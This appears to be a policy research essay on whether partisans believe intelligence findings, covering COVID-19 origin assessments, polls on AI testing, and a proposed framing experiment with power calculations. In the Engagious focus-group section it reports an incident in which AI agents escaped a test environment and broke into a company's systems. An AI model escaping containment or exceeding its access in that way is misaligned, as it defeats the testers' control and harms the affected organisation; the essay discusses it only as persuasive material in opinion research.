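In August 2021 the Director of National Intelligence published a short summary of intelligence agencies' views on the origin of COVID-19. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments, leaned towards natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One agency leaned towards a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence, and others were undecided.

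The public learned later which agencies held which views. In late February 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Energy Department had moved to the laboratory explanation with low confidence. Two days later, FBI director Christopher Wray said publicly that his bureau had long considered a laboratory incident most likely, so the FBI was the agency with moderate confidence. The CIA, which had been undecided, adopted the laboratory explanation with low confidence in January 2025. The agencies kept most of their evidence secret.

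In intelligence reports, a confidence level describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Low confidence generally means the information is fragmentary, poorly corroborated or of doubtful credibility. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but not strong enough for a firmer judgment. An agency can therefore think one explanation more likely than another and still have low confidence in its conclusion.

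Most of the change in public opinion seems to have come before these announcements. In March 2020, 37% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats told Pew that the virus had been made in a laboratory, deliberately or by accident. By July 2021, before the agencies had published their first summary, 52% of adults, including most people in both parties, told Harvard and Politico that it had leaked from one. The questions differ, because a natural virus can also leak from a laboratory, but the wording is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

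Around the time of the *Journal*'s report, YouGov found that about two-thirds of Americans, including more than four in five Republicans and slightly more than half of Democrats, thought the virus had come from a Chinese laboratory. The interviews overlapped with the news about the Energy Department and were nearly over when Wray spoke, so they can't show how either announcement affected opinion. But the belief was already so common, especially among Republicans, that the CIA's statement two years later could add little to it.

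In 2023, Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to share the FBI's conclusion, yet they viewed the bureau much less favorably. If people had simply adopted the conclusions of agencies they liked, Democrats would have been more likely to agree with the FBI. Republicans probably got their view elsewhere, including from Trump, who had blamed a laboratory since 2020, and welcomed the FBI's statement as support for it.

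Because the agencies disagreed, people could also cite whichever ones supported their view. A Democrat who favored a natural origin could cite four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, and a Republican who favored a laboratory origin could cite the FBI. Without the evidence, neither could tell whether the agencies had weighed the same reports differently or had seen different ones.

### Presidents, uncertainty and corrections

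Only the vaccine experiments separate belief in an agency from belief in a president. In 2003 Bush, Powell and the intelligence agencies all made the same claim about Iraq's weapons. The later split over that claim looks more like loyalty to Bush than trust in the CIA, since Republicans still believed it after a commission he had appointed rejected it. Republicans agreed with the FBI about COVID-19's origin while distrusting the agency. Belief does not always follow party, since most Democrats in 2003 believed a Republican administration about Iraq's weapons while opposing what it wanted to do about them.

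The uncertainty behind these claims was lost at different stages. The intelligence agencies removed it from their public summary on Iraq. The Justice Department overstated the genetic evidence when it closed the anthrax case. On COVID-19's origin, the agencies published their confidence levels, but the best-known part of each announcement was the explanation the agency preferred. Neither YouGov's question about the laboratory nor Harvard's could detect whether people had noticed the words "low confidence".

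Corrections took a long time when the evidence was secret. The Robb-Silberman commission reported 26 months after Powell's speech, and the anthrax reviewers reported 30 months after the FBI named Ivins. Hahn, however, corrected his claim about plasma within a day, because outside scientists could compare it with published results. In the Iraq and anthrax cases, outsiders whom the government had allowed to read its files produced the public correction, rather than the agency that made the claim.

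## Does a national-security framing change who believes an AI biorisk finding?

No known experiment has shown Republicans and Democrats a finding about AI and biological weapons, varied how it was framed, and measured how many believed it. Researchers have tested messages about AI, and pollsters have asked who should test AI models. The closest evidence concerns which messages worry people, which rules they support, and how they react to security warnings about China.

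### Experiments on messages about AI and China

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about human extinction had the least. The researchers, some of whom work for campaign groups, wanted to know what would move people to act. Someone can believe a warning about extinction and still not join a campaign, so the result is weak evidence about belief.

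The research firm Engagious came closer to testing the effect of a messenger in July and August 2026, when it ran focus groups in which conservatives and liberals registered their reactions to scripts as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script based its warning of catastrophe on statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The conservatives may have thought the executives had something to gain from the warning.

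For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the company's systems. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and those of both ideologies now took catastrophic risks more seriously. The groups were small, and the firm had also changed other parts of the script, so this result is only suggestive. If it holds, a public incident can persuade conservatives who aren't persuaded by a famous name, but an agency vouching for a withheld finding has no such incident to describe.

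A larger experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether governments or technology firms would be responsible and whether the purpose was safety or innovation. This design can separate the effect of a messenger from that of a frame, but the experiment measured which rules participants preferred rather than whether they believed a finding.

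Two experiments on China combined a security warning with a president's name. In 2019 the political scientist Rachel Myrick gave Americans a summary of intelligence warnings about China and attributed it either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. Her results suggested that Trump's name pushed the parties' views on foreign policy further apart. In September 2023 other researchers repeated the experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans and added a version attributed to the Biden administration. But in this experiment, support for tougher policies, such as higher military spending, rose in both parties whichever name people saw.

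In 2023, reading the warnings increased people's support for acting against China but did not significantly increase their belief that China was a threat. The researchers thought the president's name mattered little because the parties already agreed about China. If so, the result might not hold for a danger that the parties see differently.

### Polls on AI biorisk and testing

The closest poll on AI biorisk is the *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) by Demand Progress, an advocacy group. In September 2025, 63% of adults said AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, 17% said it could not and 20% were unsure. The question gave biological weapons as an example, along with chemical and nuclear weapons and blackmailing users, so someone worried only about blackmail would also have said yes. The results are given for all adults and for registered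 voters, but not by party.

Other polls also give results by party on who should check AI models. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI 2025), which favors regulation, asked several such questions in January 2025. The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* describes a May 2026 YouGov poll of 1,000 people, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported on another AIPI poll that June.

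| Poll | What people supported | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, January 2025 | A law to make the US AI Safety Institute permanent | 63% | 48% | +15 |
| AIPI, January 2025 | Safety measures certified by a government board, over no regulation | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Institute for Family Studies, May 2026 | White House vetting of AI models | 79% (Harris voters) | 90% (Trump voters) | −11 |
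| AIPI, June 2026, in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram | A formal review before wide release | 76% | 64% | +12 |

Only the second question in the table mentioned biological weapons. In that question, the board would check whether developers had accounted for extreme risks, including the use of AI to create bioweapons and launch cyberattacks. Republicans and Democrats gave identical answers, but the alternative was no regulation, which few people in either party wanted.

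Naming the institute produced a partisan gap, though more Republicans were unsure about the law (38%) than opposed it (14%). AIPI ran the poll during the week of Trump's inauguration, when the institute was still associated with Biden.

In the Institute for Family Studies poll, Trump voters were 11 points more likely than Harris voters to support vetting when the question named the White House. When the pollsters left out the White House and asked about testing AI for national security and for child and family safety, the two groups were equally supportive. Overall, 88% of voters wanted testing for national security and 87% wanted it for children and families. The national-security framing therefore did not noticeably increase support compared with the family-safety framing, though support was so high that there was little room for a difference.

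The same article quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, who compared the proposed vetting to the FDA's approval of drugs, so in this case a White House messenger used a health frame.

Time reported on an older AIPI poll that put the danger in security terms. 75% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats preferred a careful approach that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries over a race for extremely powerful AI. AIPI gave everyone the same wording, so we can't tell whether a public health framing would have drawn as much support.

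People seem to prefer testers outside government. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology and national security, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted the companies to do it (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). People could choose more than one. "The government" could mean the FBI to one person and the CDC to another, so the results can't show which agency either party would prefer.

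Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that registered voters were split in December 2025 over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports that 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems, and the same share wanted companies to publish their safety test results. More people may want independent experts to run tests than would believe an expert panel that kept its evidence secret.

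### How partisan is AI?

Republicans and Democrats hardly differ on the broadest questions about AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported in July that 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. An AP-NORC poll that autumn found that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) were puzzled that AI had not become strongly polarizing, and studied the reasons with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

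The parties differ more on more specific questions. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought that summer that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Both figures had risen slightly since the spring, so the parties were not moving apart on that question. Their views of AI companies, however, diverged. The Washington Times (2026) reported from the Axios Harris poll that the parties viewed the companies about equally in 2024, but two years later Democrats had almost no favorable view of them, while Republicans' views had improved.

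Opinions of Trump's handling of AI are already partisan. Pew Research Center's *Confidence in Trump declines on several issues* (2026) has October 2026 figures for comparing them with opinions of him on military force and healthcare.

| Confident that Trump can make good decisions about | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Using military force | 69% | 10% |
| Healthcare policy | 65% | 8% |
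| AI policy | 57% | 10% |

Suppose people judged Trump on AI biorisk just as they judge him on whichever subject the label names. Republicans' confidence in him would then be 12 points higher with a security label than with an AI label, but only 4 points higher than with a health label. Among Democrats, the label would make almost no difference. People are unlikely to follow labels so closely, and confidence in a president's decisions is different from belief in a laboratory result. Still, these figures give little reason to expect a security framing to have a large advantage over a health framing.

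### Four predictions

All four predictions below are inferences from evidence on other subjects. Nobody has tested any of them on an AI biorisk finding.

| Prediction | Inferred from | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The security label wins Republicans and loses Democrats | Republicans' higher ratings of the military and the FBI | With the attester unchanged, the label raises belief among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats |
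| The label works only for the president's party | The partisan flips in agency ratings | The party that responds to the label changes when the presidency changes parties |
| The label raises concern without raising belief | The climate and China experiments | People who see the label worry more but are no likelier to think the finding is true |
| The label changes little | The parties' similar views of AI's risks | The effect is close to zero in both parties, in a sample large enough to detect a useful one |

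In the climate experiments, the security frame alone did not reliably persuade Republicans, so the polls about agencies may not show that a security label would win them over. AI adds a further difficulty, since many Republicans associate AI and security with an American advantage. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to expect AI to improve national security. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans also gave more importance than Democrats to competing with countries such as China. A Republican who hears "national security" might therefore think of a race that the United States has to win, and so have a reason to resent bad news about an American model.

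Democrats would not necessarily reject the national-security label either. In the same Gallup survey, 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years, and this belief was common across demographic groups. Democrats who distrust the Pentagon may still accept that AI could help an enemy.

While Trump is in office, Republicans could be more likely to believe the finding either because of its national-security label or because their party holds the presidency. Only a Democratic presidency could separate these explanations. The 11-point gap over White House vetting fits both. The 2023 China experiment is some evidence against the second, because a warning from the other party's president worked about as well as any other warning.

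The prediction that a security label raises concern without raising belief has the best experimental support, from McCright's climate experiment and the 2023 experiment on China. But both subjects were more familiar than AI biorisk. If the prediction is right, a security label could help an agency win money for biodefense without reducing the number of people who doubt that the model is dangerous.

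If the national-security label has little effect now, that may not last. People who have not yet heard their party's leaders argue about AI biorisk can judge a finding without knowing which side they are supposed to take. If party leaders take sides, the label could start to matter, so an experiment that found no effect in 2026 would need repeating even without a new president.

### Audiences that party does not define

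Members of Congress can see classified material because of their office, but their aides need security clearances. Legislators who read the evidence can also question the people who ran the tests. A security label could affect which legislators get that chance, because the finding may go to the intelligence and armed services committees instead of the health committees. Legislators from both parties who had seen the evidence could then vouch for it to their own voters. This is also an inference, but in the climate experiments Republican leaders sometimes changed Republicans' views more than the military did.

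Biosecurity researchers would care more about a study's method than its national-security label. They would want to know who graded the plans, what help the comparison group had and whether the graders knew which plans came from people using the model. A security classification could prevent them from finding out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an argument by Merlin Stein and others that public auditors with security clearances should evaluate critical risks. That would let some specialists see the full evidence, but colleagues without clearances would still have to rely on their judgment.

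The largest of these audiences is probably people who are suspicious of AI companies. In the Verasight survey, 43% of adults thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Majorities in both parties are wary of the companies. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025), only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to give safety enough priority, and 81% of Democrats and 74% of Republicans said large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

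These people can doubt a finding for opposite reasons. Some think companies exaggerate dangers to advertise their models or to win rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, and others think companies play dangers down to avoid regulation. A security label could strengthen both suspicions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that major AI companies have adopted the language of national security, and that treating AI leadership as a security matter makes it very hard to argue for meaningful regulation. A reader persuaded by this might see the label as lobbying, even when an agency uses it.

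For this audience, whether the source vouching for a finding is independent of the AI companies probably matters more than the national-security framing. An agency that depends on the developer's voluntary cooperation, as the Commerce Department's testing center does, would have to show that it can publish results the developer dislikes.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Everyone in the experiment would read the same short finding. It could resemble Anthropic's result that weapons plans written with an unprotected model scored about two and a half times as high as plans written with the internet alone. They would also read that the company was keeping the plans secret.

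The researchers would then randomize the framing and the confirming agency separately. Half the participants would read that the finding matters for national security, and the other half that it matters for public health, in passages of equal length. Within each half, some would read that FBI scientists had examined the evidence and confirmed the finding, and others that CDC scientists had. A further group would read the finding with no framing or agency confirmation, to show what people believe on the company's word alone. The FBI and the CDC are suitable because pollsters have tracked opinion of both through a reversal in which party rates them more highly. The researchers could also test confirmation by an independent scientific panel, which the Gallup results suggest many people would prefer, but each added source would require more participants.

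Neither agency has confirmed such a finding. Participants should therefore know that the case is hypothetical, although they may then take it less seriously. Deceiving them and explaining afterwards would be riskier than in most experiments, because a false report about biological weapons could spread before the correction.

The main question would ask participants how likely they think it is, from 0 to 100, that the finding is true. Separate questions would ask how worried they are and whether they support restrictions on the model, so that the researchers do not mistake greater concern for greater belief. The researchers would also ask how likely the agency would be to confirm the finding if it were true, and how likely if it were false, to calculate each person's likelihood ratio. They should ask these two questions a few days before the others, so that people do not adjust their opinion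 of the agency to fit their answer about the finding.

Because opposing arguments mattered so much in McCright's climate experiment, some participants should also read a critic's reply arguing that the written plans might never work in a laboratory.

The researchers would repeat the experiment, with the same wording and new participants, after the next president takes office in January 2029. If a Democrat won, the repeat would show whether the label had begun to work better on Democrats. If another Republican won, it could show only whether the earlier results depended on Trump himself. A quicker but weaker test would randomize the president's name now, as Burnitt and colleagues did for the EPA.

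### How many people it would take

The sample has to be large because the question concerns a difference between two effects. For simplicity, count each participant as either believing the finding or not. The label's effect on Republicans is the share who believe it with the security frame minus the share who believe it with the health frame, and its effect on Democrats is the same subtraction. The quantity of interest is the gap between the two:

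difference = (Republicans, security − Republicans, health) − (Democrats, security − Democrats, health)

This comparison involves four groups. If each group has *n* people and about half of them believe the finding, which is when chance variation is greatest, each group's share of believers has a variance of 0.25/*n*. The four variances add up to 1/*n*, so the standard error of the difference, its typical error from chance, is 1/√*n*.

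Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the difference then has to be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). This gives

*n* = (2.8 / difference)²

| Difference between the parties in the label's effect | People in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
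| 10 points | 784 | about 3,100 |
| 5 points | 3,136 | about 12,500 |

Detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many respondents. A typical poll of 1,000 people, divided into these four groups, could reliably detect only differences of at least about 18 points, so finding no difference in a small poll would not show that the label has no effect.

The totals count only Republicans and Democrats, including leaners. Annenberg classed about 12% of its respondents as independents, and at that rate the researchers would need to recruit about 3,560 people to get 3,136 partisans. The group that sees neither a frame nor an attester would require more people. Asking people how likely they think the finding is before they see the frame would reduce the number needed. If their earlier and later answers correlated at 0.6, adjusting for the earlier ones would cut the 3,136 to about 2,000,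 though some people might stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

Because the frame and the agency vouching for the finding vary separately, the same sample of 3,136 people can also be used to test whether Republicans and Democrats react differently to the FBI and the CDC. A much larger sample is needed to test whether the security frame works better with the FBI than with the CDC, and whether that advantage differs by party. This test compares eight groups instead of four, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 12,500 people.

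The repeat after 2029 would need its own sample. If the label's effect were 10 points larger among Republicans than among Democrats under Trump, and 10 points larger among Democrats under his successor, the difference between the parties would change by 20 points. Detecting that change would take about 1,570 people each time, while detecting a 10-point change would take about 6,300 each time.
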